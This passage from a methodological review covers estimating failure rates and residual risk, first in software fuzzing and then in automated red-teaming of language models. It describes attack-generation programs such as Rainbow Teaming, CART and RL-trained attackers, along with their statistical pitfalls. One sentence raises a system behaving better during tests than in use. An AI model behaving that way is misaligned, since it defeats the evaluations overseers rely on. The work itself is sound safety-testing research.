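Böhme (2023) uses a bug that appears only when the input is "bad!" to show the advantage of starting from a similar input. A fuzzer that picks four characters at random, each from 256 possible values, has about one chance in four billion of triggering the bug. If the fuzzer starts from "bad?" and replaces one randomly chosen character with a random value, the chance is one in 1,024.

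A greybox fuzzer can find "bad?" by itself. Suppose the program checks the characters in order, so that each correct one leads to new code, and the fuzzer starts from an input with no correct characters. It keeps inputs beginning with "b", then "ba", then "bad". If it chooses among its seeds at random, it needs about 10,000 tests on average to find the bug. Because each test makes a single change to a seed, the chance of triggering the bug is zero at the start and rises to one in 4,096 per test once the fuzzer has all four seeds.

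The Good-Turing estimate misses this increase. Soon after the fuzzer keeps "bad?", it changes the last character to something other than "!" and reaches the same code again. By then, no behaviour has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though the bug is easier to find than before. This error is called *adaptive bias*. It arises because the chance of a discovery rises as the search adapts, but the estimate treats old and new tests as draws from one unchanging distribution.

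Early evidence suggested that this might not matter much. In *STADS*, Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the standard estimators had reasonably low bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the true risk. After the estimate falls to an acceptable level, the fuzzer might need to run orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. Run length may explain some of the difference, since *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, adaptive bias shrinks as the run goes on.

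An adaptive search can overstate the failure rate, as an earlier section showed, and understate the remaining risk in the same run, because the two biases concern different quantities. Take the earlier loop with 20% fresh draws, whose measured failure rate approached 40% although the true prevalence was 1%. Suppose half of that 1% comes from kinds of failure that the program has not yet found. The program has followed up every kind it found, so none has appeared exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is zero. If only fresh draws can reveal new kinds, the true chance is $0.2 \times 0.5\% = 0.1\%$.

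The raw failure rate therefore greatly overestimates prevalence, while the Good-Turing estimate underestimates what the search will find next. The two errors need separate corrections. A user's chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure is a third quantity, equal to 0.5%. The tester can estimate it by applying the Good-Turing formula to the fresh draws alone, although a sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate.

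### Correcting for a search that learns

In the 2018 roadmap *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme proposed correcting adaptive bias after the fact, as adaptive cluster sampling does with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Adaptive cluster sampling seemed a natural model because interesting behaviours in software can also lie in narrow regions, such as files that begin with exactly the right bytes. Böhme also noted that testers, unlike ecologists, can measure the bias during a run by comparing each prediction with what happens next.

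The estimators that followed do not use inverse inclusion probabilities. Thompson's correction is difficult to apply to fuzzing because it requires a fixed, symmetric neighbourhood, which random changes to a seed seldom provide. It also estimates a total over a fixed population, whereas the discovery probability changes whenever the fuzzer keeps a new seed.

Böhme and colleagues instead developed two kinds of estimator in 2021. The *reset* estimator counts the behaviours seen exactly once since a recent seed joined the collection, ignoring earlier tests. The *mean local* estimator keeps separate counts for each seed and combines them:

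$$\hat U = \sum_t q_t\,\frac{f_1^{(t)}}{n_t},$$

where $q_t$ is the current chance of choosing seed $t$, $n_t$ is the number of tests made from it, and $f_1^{(t)}$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in those tests. (Seeds with no tests or no such behaviours get default values above zero.)

Suppose the fuzzer has run 9,000 tests from an old seed, with 9 behaviours seen once, and 100 from a new seed, with 5 different behaviours seen once. It now picks the new seed 10% of the time. The mean local estimate is $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$. Pooling all the tests would give only 14 in 9,100, or 0.15%, because the new seed accounts for a tenth of current tests but about a hundredth of past ones. Like importance sampling, the mean local estimator uses selection probabilities that the program already has. Liyanage reports that this estimator almost never underestimated the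 discovery probability, but says that both kinds of estimator rest on strong intuitions rather than a full statistical justification.

A tester also wants to know whether to keep testing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the *coverage rate*, the number of new pieces of code that the next unit of testing will reach. The method shuffles the order of the results within a stretch of a greybox run. The shuffled stretch no longer shows the search improving, so it resembles a blackbox run and standard estimators apply. Estimates from many stretches fall roughly along a straight line when coverage rate is plotted against run length, both on logarithmic scales, and extending the line gives the forecast.

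On four of five programs, the forecasts' error was less than about a tenth that of an existing method from ecology. The forecasts did especially well at long range, up to three times the length of the run so far. But the method assumes that the line stays straight. It also predicts how much new code the fuzzer will reach, which may be quite different from how many failures it will find.

### One test can show many new things

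In software, a single test may reach hundreds of pieces of new code, and the Good-Turing formula counts each of them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and $f_1/n$ becomes 10.21. This ratio estimates the expected number of new elements in the next test, which can exceed 1 and is at least as large as the probability of finding any.

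The remedy is to count the *tests* that contain at least one element seen exactly once. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3%. Lee and Böhme adapted this approach from a method that Ma and Chao developed for Chinese poetry, where certain characters tend to occur together. It would also suit a chatbot that can break several rules in new ways in a single answer.

In blackbox fuzzing, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. A tester using the new estimator would have stopped after 7 minutes, while one using the Good-Turing estimator would have continued for nearly 6 hours. The improvement was much smaller for programs in which tests reached fewer elements together.

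Lee and Böhme also used the new count in the mean local estimator and tested it on 24-hour greybox runs of eight programs. The table shows their average errors as ratios, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Estimator | Average error in the estimated discovery probability |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean local, counting tests | About 33 times too high |

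An estimate 33 times too high wastes testing time, but one 2,600 times too low could lead a tester to stop while discoveries are still common. In some programs, much of the overestimate came from new seeds the fuzzer had not used, because each adds a large default value to the estimate.

The discovery probability can be a very loose upper bound on the chance of finding a bug, since most newly reached code works properly. In blackbox runs on four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, Lee and Böhme's estimates were on average roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding a new bug, and the Good-Turing estimates were roughly 125 to 3,600 times that chance. Someone testing an AI system can avoid much of this gap by counting only new kinds of failure instead of every new kind of answer, but they need a reliable way to sort failures into kinds.

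Some researchers hope that testers can wait until adaptive bias becomes negligible. Liyanage's 2023 doctoral thesis proposed that this has happened once the number of behaviours seen exactly once falls to the number seen exactly twice. If all behaviours are equally likely, the number seen once is from then on at least the number still unseen. This can fail when some behaviours are much rarer than others. For example, if 100 behaviours each have a probability of about 1% and another 1,000 share a total probability of one in a million, then after about 200 tests roughly 27 behaviours will have appeared once and 27 twice, while more than 1,000 remain unseen.

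*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test whether real programs behave like this. The report was registered before the experiments and contains no results. The researchers will compare greybox and blackbox runs to see whether the two kinds of run give matching estimates of the total reachable code once the two counts are equal. They will also generate ten programs with a known total and run the fuzzer on each 30 times for at least a week.

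### When users are the sample

A fuzzer's discovery probability depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, so it doesn't measure how often users will encounter a new failure. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from beta testers, who use the software before its release. If these testers are a random sample of users and $s$ defects have appeared exactly once in $n$ reports, then $s/n$ estimates the chance that the next user encounters a defect nobody has reported.

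The data must record every encounter with a defect, including repeats. If each defect were listed only once, every defect would look as if it had appeared once, and the estimate would always be 100%. If $n$ counts only users who met a defect, $s/n$ estimates the share of *defect encounters* that involve a new defect, rather than the share of all users who meet one. If that share is 5% and only 1% of users meet any defect, the chance that a random user meets a new one is 0.05%.

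The bound in the title holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters. The estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who wants a limit that rarely falls below the true value would have to add a margin for sampling error.

The estimate also applies only to the current version of the software. One defect can hide another, for instance when a crash at sign-in prevents users from reaching a broken menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden defects cannot affect more users than the defects that hide them. But if the sign-in crash is common and already known, it contributes nothing to $s/n$, and repairing it could expose many users to the broken menu. The developer therefore needs new data after the repair.

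### What a search that finds nothing shows

Böhme's roadmap began with a visit to a company that sold a fuzzer for certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company said that the decision to stop was based mostly on experience. Böhme proposes publishing a limit on the remaining risk instead, but this limit covers only failures that the fuzzer can trigger and the checker can recognise. If an app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate that, even a perfect estimate of the fuzzer's discovery probability will not account for the failure. Böhme therefore interprets the estimate as the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer, and no more resources than the tester, finds something the tester missed.

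Kaur, who works in the research lab of the security company APIsec, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. Suppose the dangerous system fails on 0.1% of tests and the safe one on 0.05%. In 520 independent tests, the dangerous system produces no failures 59% of the time and the safe one 77% of the time. The ratio is

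$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who initially gave the system a 50% chance of being dangerous would lower that only to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the same person would lower it to about 7%. A clean result is more informative when failures would have been common enough to expect some.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Suppose a safe system fails half as often as a dangerous one. For a clean result (no failures) to shift the odds tenfold towards safety, a tester needs 458 tests if the dangerous system's failure rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With a maximum of 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger if that rate is below about 0.0014%. The required shift depends on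 the stakes: if releasing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, someone who starts with even odds needs a hundredfold shift.

These limits assume independent tests with fixed failure rates. An adaptive campaign counts as a single trial, however many attempts it contains, so what matters is how often the *whole campaign* succeeds against each kind of system. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones, a campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of

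$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac19.$$

That single result is as informative as about 4,400 clean tests for distinguishing between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, the ratio is two thirds, and five independent campaigns that find nothing provide slightly less evidence than the single result above. If it succeeds equally often against both, finding nothing provides no evidence. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a clean result informative. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, not as measurements of real campaigns.

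To measure the success rate against dangerous systems, the tester needs a *positive control*, a model already known to have the flaw. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If a campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 independent runs on the control, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a 10% success rate against safe systems, finding nothing would reduce the odds of danger ninefold if the true rate against dangerous systems were 90%, but would only halve them if it were 55%.

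The success rate against acceptably safe systems is harder to measure because the tester must first know that a system is acceptably safe. A flaw may also be easier to find in the control than in the system under test. If the system behaves better during tests than in use and the control does not, the campaign could find the flaw in the control nearly every time and still miss the same flaw in the system.

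## Applying the designs to automated red-teaming

No published work appears to apply adaptive cluster sampling or respondent-driven sampling to red-teaming language models. The closest published method is DeepEST, which Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo built for image classifiers, based on Thompson's adaptive web sampling (*Operation is the hardest teacher*, 2021). Most red-teaming programs choose tests in ways that rule out the estimators of both survey designs, but testers can fix this in some programs by changing how prompts are drawn.

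### How the programs choose their tests

The simplest program is a *fixed generator*, a language model that writes attacks from the same instructions every time, with no feedback on the results. Freenor and colleagues used one to write their 384 attacks before they began to improve it. If the tester keeps every attack, including repeats, the attacks are independent draws from one distribution, so the share that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the generator's success rate.

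Other programs mutate successful prompts and archive the best ones. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts prompts into cells by type of risk and style of attack. It picks a stored prompt, has a language model alter it, and keeps the new version if it draws a more harmful response than the prompt already in that cell. The search by Wei and colleagues starts from curated seeds in six categories and alters their wording, sentence structure, context or method of attack. It keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher or adds variety.

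*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far and tests whichever prompt the model rates as most promising, with some allowance for uncertainty. A *bandit* program chooses among a few options, such as categories of risk, and returns more often to those that have produced failures. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use Thompson sampling for this. If category $r$ has produced $f_r$ failures in $n_r$ tests, the program draws

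$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r+1,\ n_r-f_r+1)$$

and picks the category with the highest draw. Between a category with 5 failures in 10 tests and one with 1 in 10, it would pick the latter about 3% of the time. A language model then writes a test for the chosen category. It has to vary features such as topic, language and format, so that the program does not keep rewording one successful prompt.

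A program can also train its attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that succeed, so the attacker changes as the search goes on. Zhang and colleagues give the example of AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker and a defender together in multi-turn conversations.

Finally, some programs revise their own strategy in words. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that shows a language model the target's benchmark results and written reasoning. The model proposes a weakness and writes new questions to test for it. The program then groups the questions the target got wrong and describes the weakness each group shows. For example, it found that OpenAI's o3-mini tends to make things up when a prompt repeats a false claim. Brown and colleagues found hundreds of weaknesses this way, but they say it is not obvious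 how to interpret scores from tests written to be hard for one model. The program also discards the questions the target got right, so its output can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Which estimators apply

Adaptive cluster sampling requires a random initial sample, a fixed symmetric neighbourhood and full expansion of every cluster the sample hits. *Snowball sampling from graphs* (2020) calls this last property being network exhaustive. Importance weighting instead requires recorded selection probabilities. The table describes the programs as testers usually run them.

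| Program | Random initial sample? | Fixed symmetric neighbourhood? | Expands clusters fully? | Selection probabilities? | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator | Only from its own distribution | No | No | Yes, if the tester can read its token probabilities | Plain success rate, for that generator's attacks |
| Mutation with an archive | No | No | No | Rarely | None |
| Bayesian optimisation | Sometimes | No | No | Zero for all but the top-rated prompt | Failure rate of the random start, if there is one |
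| Bandit over categories | Usually not | No | No | For categories but not prompts | None |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | No | No | No | Yes, if the tester saves every version | None for real use |
| Agent that revises its strategy | No | No | No | No | None |
| DeepEST | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Thompson's estimator for adaptive web sampling |

Each importance weight requires both the attacker's probability of sampling the prompt and the prompt's probability in the population. In a bank of $N$ prompts, the population probability is $1/N$. For free text, nobody knows the chance that a user will type a particular sentence. Kim and colleagues could calculate both probabilities only because they defined their population as all the ways of filling the blanks in a template.

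A bandit program is easy to repair so that each prompt has a known selection probability. The tester first sorts the prompt bank into categories, and the program draws a prompt at random from whichever category it chooses. It can find the probability of choosing each category by simulating its Thompson sampling step many times. If it has a 3% chance of choosing a category of 1,000 prompts, each prompt in that category has a selection probability of 0.00003. Mixing in some random draws from the whole bank keeps these probabilities from becoming too small.

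The weights are necessary even if the tester only wants the failure rate within one category. Suppose a program tests one prompt from a category and tests a second only if the first produces a failure. If half of the category's prompts produce failures, the program records a failure rate of 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, which is too low because the program never runs a second test that could correct a 0%.

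An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs a different correction. Once training ends, the tester can freeze the attacker and draw new attacks from it. The share of these attacks that succeed is an unbiased estimate of that attacker's success rate. The tester should exclude attacks from the training run because earlier versions of the attacker generated them.

### Obstacles to using the survey designs

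Mutations that lead from one prompt to another usually don't lead back. With pass-or-fail outcomes, this doesn't bias the Hansen-Hurwitz form of adaptive cluster sampling, because the estimate is just the failure rate of the initial sample. With graded scores, it can bias the estimate. Suppose prompt A scores 5 for harm, prompt B scores 10, and the search expands around any score of 5 or more. If each prompt leads to the other, both are counted as their average, 7.5, which gives the correct total of 15. If A leads to B but B doesn't lead back, A is still counted as 7.5 but B is counted as 10, and the total becomes 17.5. Red-teaming programs choose mutations that make responses worse, so this error will tend to exaggerate the average harm.

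In respondent-driven sampling, the weights depend on each prompt's degree, which is the number of prompts that could have led to it. This number is unknown because nobody can list all the texts that a language model might have reworded into a given prompt. Counting only the parents that the program found is a poor substitute, because the count rises with the time spent searching that area. The Metropolis-Hastings walk has the same problem, since it needs the probability of a move in each direction. Both designs therefore require the tester to list the prompts and their links before the search begins.

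Near-duplicates add another complication. Programs often discard a new prompt that is too close to an earlier one, which changes the selection probabilities. If the generator writes prompt $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and it has a total probability $R$ of writing something that the program would discard, then the next prompt tested is $x$ with probability

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-R}.$$

If the program discards 40% of candidates, a tester who records only $q(x)$ will use weights that are two thirds too large. Prompts in the discarded region also have no chance of selection. It is simpler to merge near-duplicates in the bank before sampling and count each remaining prompt as the number it replaced.

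The attacker affects the result at least as much as the target does. Zhang and colleagues ran CART against Kimi K2.6, using the same seven models as attackers and judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77% across the 49 combinations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the rate was 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the attacks and 77% when GPT-5.5 did. Differences between attackers accounted for 74% of the variation, and differences between judges for 6%. A developer who updates the attacker between two releases therefore cannot tell from the measured rates whether the target has improved.

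Testers also tend to start from whatever prompts are at hand. One of CART's seed sets has 76 curated cases, mostly from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. These are sensible places to look for failures, but their probabilities of selection are unknown, so no weighting can make them represent a wider population.

Attack prompts also differ from ordinary requests. Kaur compared two well-known attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The embeddings of the benchmark prompts were about 3.5 times as similar to one another as to those of the real queries. The real queries cover only ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. A tester should treat ordinary users and attackers as two populations, each with its own failure rate.

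### When a prompt fails only sometimes

The proofs for adaptive cluster sampling assume that every outcome is a fixed number that the tester observes. But a chatbot may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next, so the networks can change while the tester is exploring them.

Suppose a bank of 10,000 prompts contains 60 that are all neighbours of one another. The chatbot fails on each of these 60 prompts 20% of the time and never fails on the rest. The tester runs 200 random initial prompts once each. When one fails, the tester tries each of its neighbours up to ten times and counts any that fail at least once.

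The search then finds about 54 failing prompts. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator assumes that the initial sample had a 66% chance of hitting a network of that size. But the search starts only if an initial prompt from the group fails on its single attempt, which happens in 21% of samples. The estimate is about 81 failures when the search starts and zero otherwise, so it averages 17. This average matches neither the 12 failures expected from running every prompt once nor the 54 prompts that would fail at least once in ten attempts.

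The tester can fix this by making the unit a prompt together with a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in the model's answer. The tester gives each prompt one seed in advance, and the pair either passes or fails. The networks are then fixed again and the proof holds, so the estimate is unbiased for the number of failing pairs, which averages 12 over seeds.

The tester can run each prompt once and keep the result, however the sampling reached that prompt, provided that the answers do not depend on the order of the tests. The answers do not have to be reproducible from their seeds. A tester who is looking for prompts that fail at least once in ten attempts can give each prompt ten seeds, but must then run every initial prompt ten times too.

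Field surveys have a related problem, because observers can overlook animals. Thompson and the statistician George Seber studied adaptive designs with such imperfect detection in the 1990s. If observers see 80% of animals, dividing the count by 0.8 corrects an ordinary survey, but in an adaptive one an overlooked animal can also keep the search from reaching its neighbours. A good answer from an unreliable chatbot is a real pass and should count as one in the failure rate, so the closer parallel to an overlooked animal is a bad answer that the judge misses.

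Testing new prompts gives a more precise estimate of prevalence than repeating the same ones. Suppose 5% of prompts fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, so that 1% of answers are failures. A thousand prompts with one answer each give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, while 100 prompts with ten answers each give 0.52 points.

Repeating a prompt helps measure how reliably it fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for single prompts settle after about 20 to 50 answers. This can hold only for fairly common failures, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 50 answers, which would leave the estimate at zero.

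Another way to reduce the number of tests is to repeat the prompts for which the model's behaviour is least certain. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a method of this kind needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than repeating every prompt equally often on tasks for AI agents. It had little advantage on a set of jailbreak requests, because the model refused nearly all of them in the same way.

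### Judge errors when failures are rare

In an earlier example, the prevalence was 0.1% and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of passes. If the judge also flags only 90% of real failures, it flags about 109 responses in 10,000 random tests, 9 of which are real failures. The measured failure rate is then 1.09%, and repairing half of the failures would lower it only to about 1.04%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If $f$ is the share of responses flagged, and TPR and FPR are the shares of failures and passes that the judge flags, then

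$$\hat p = \frac{f-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Here this gives $(0.0109-0.01)/0.89 \approx 0.1\%$, which matches the true prevalence. But the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, more than the prevalence, even if the tester knows both error rates exactly. Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate are an even bigger problem. If the true rate is 1.1% rather than the assumed 1%, the corrected estimate averages 0.21%, and if it is 0.9%, the average is slightly below zero. Measuring the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 responses that people had already confirmed to be harmless.

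Having people check only the 109 flagged responses is much cheaper. If they confirm 9, the estimate is 0.09% with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. This leaves out failures the judge missed, so the tester also needs to know what share of failures the judge detects. An adaptive search supplies plenty of failures for measuring that share, but because the same judge guides the search, they are mainly ones it can detect. Failures reported by users or found by human testers make a fairer set.

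Judges can agree on most verdicts and still disagree too often to measure rare failures reliably. When six other models reviewed the verdicts from one CART run, they agreed with 97.1% of the hallucination verdicts. The remaining 2.9% would be a minor problem at a failure rate of 30%, but it is 29 times a failure rate of 0.1%. When Zhang and colleagues had all seven judges score the same set of responses from Kimi, the measured failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

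In an adaptive design, people should confirm a flagged failure before the program tests its neighbours. With the error rates above, 200 initial tests would produce an average of 0.2 correct flags and 2 false ones, so without confirmation the program would run most of its follow-up tests near harmless responses.

### A random sample and a separate search

The safest way to get both a failure rate and a good collection of failures is to estimate the rate from a random sample and run a separate adaptive search, using any method, to find failures. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this loses nothing compared with the Hansen-Hurwitz form of adaptive cluster sampling.

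Before testing, the tester writes down the population, the definition of a failure, the size of the random sample and the method of judging. Kaur recommends registering such choices publicly, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The tester then draws the random sample, runs each prompt once and has people check the flagged responses. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a uniform sample from a pool of inputs gives an unbiased estimate for the wider distribution if the pool was drawn at random from that distribution. Results from a pool of prompts written for the test support claims about that pool only.

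The search can use results from the random sample, but its findings must not influence that sample or change which of its tests count. Failures in the random sample make good starting points for the search, which can also start from known failures, user reports and benchmark cases.

After a repair, the tester needs a new random sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts fail, a sample of 200 contains two of them, and the developer fixes only those two. Running the same 200 prompts again would give a failure rate of zero, although the prevalence among all 10,000 has fallen only from 1% to 0.98%.

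For every test, in both parts, the program should log:

- the prompt, the response, the version of the target, its settings and any seed;
- whether the prompt was a random draw, a chosen seed or a mutation, and if a mutation, of which prompt and by which operator;
- the selection probability, where the program can calculate it;
- the judge's verdict and version, and any human verdict;
- the candidates that the program discarded without testing.

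CART already records some of this. It labels each test by whether it repeats a benchmark case, adapts one, uses one in another strategy, or starts without one. Passing results need to be logged as carefully as failures, because a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone.

The random and adaptive tests also need separate reports. Suppose 3 of 600 random prompts fail, and 1,400 adaptive tests find 85 confirmed failures of 9 kinds. The tester should report a prevalence of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.5%, then list the 9 kinds of failure with the search method and its budget.

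Kaur's template for reporting a result with no failures includes the unit counted, the exact numbers of tests and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation between similar prompts. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both tests and failures, and none with the correlation.

### Dividing the budget

The random sample should be just large enough to support the decision that depends on the failure rate, and the remaining tests can go to the search. The table shows what can be learned from random samples of different sizes.

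| Random tests | 95% upper limit if none fail | Chance of at least one failure if prevalence is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |

If a developer will release a system only when its failure rate is below 0.3%, the random sample needs at least 1,000 tests. If the budget cannot cover this, the tester should say so, because more searching cannot replace the missing random tests. Most of the budget should go to the search early in development, when the system will change anyway, and to the random sample just before release.

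A tester could instead try to get both results from a single set of tests, as DeepEST does. It picks its first test at random, then makes a random draw 20% of the time and otherwise favours inputs that a risk score marks as likely failures. The score comes from the classifier, for example its confidence in its answer. The search therefore follows predicted failures rather than actual ones, although it records its selection probabilities in the same way as adaptive web sampling.

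Guerriero and colleagues ran 200 tests at a time on five image classifiers. DeepEST, when guided by confidence, found between 2 and 24 times as many failures as random sampling. On one classifier of handwritten digits, it found an average of 45 of the 95 failures among 10,000 images, compared with 2 for random sampling. Its estimates were less precise than random sampling's on all five classifiers, with seven times the variance on one. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data was more precise than random sampling on three of the five classifiers, but found only 2 to 9 times as many failures.

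The method did less well on language models. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried it and 12 other ways of choosing tests on 17 models trained to classify computer code. The table gives typical results for 200 tests, with DeepEST guided by confidence. (The 77 failures for random sampling are implied by the models' accuracy.)

| Task | Failures found, random | Failures found, DeepEST | Error, random | Error, DeepEST | Random tests with the same precision as DeepEST |
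|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicated code | 41 | 76 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points | 40 |
| Recognising shortcuts that need later repair | 80 | 102 | 3.4 points | 8.2 points | 34 |
| Recognising security flaws | 77 | 95 | 3.4 points | 8.5 points | 32 |

If Asgari and colleagues kept the original settings, about 40 of DeepEST's 200 tests were random draws. The last column suggests that those 40 alone would have estimated the failure rate at least as precisely as all 200 did, and that the other 160 helped only to find failures. A tester could therefore have chosen the 160 with any search method, without recording selection probabilities, and estimated the failure rate just as well.

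This result is limited because most of these models failed often, on up to 58% of inputs, whereas adaptive designs are meant for rare failures. DeepEST also uses Thompson's original estimator, and the levelled version might have done better. *ProEval* (2026) includes the levelled estimator among its baselines for testing generative models, where the results of 11 models guide the choice of tests. Using DeepEST on a chatbot would require a new risk score, since a free-form answer has no single confidence value.

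In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the two methods that estimated accuracy best divided the inputs into strata by risk score and sampled at random within each. On duplicated code, the better one had an error of 1.9 to 2.3 points, depending on the score, compared with 2.5 for simple random sampling. At best, this is equivalent to increasing a simple random sample from 200 inputs to about 350. Both methods found about as many failures as simple random sampling did, so they would suit the random part of the protocol, with the search still used to find failures.
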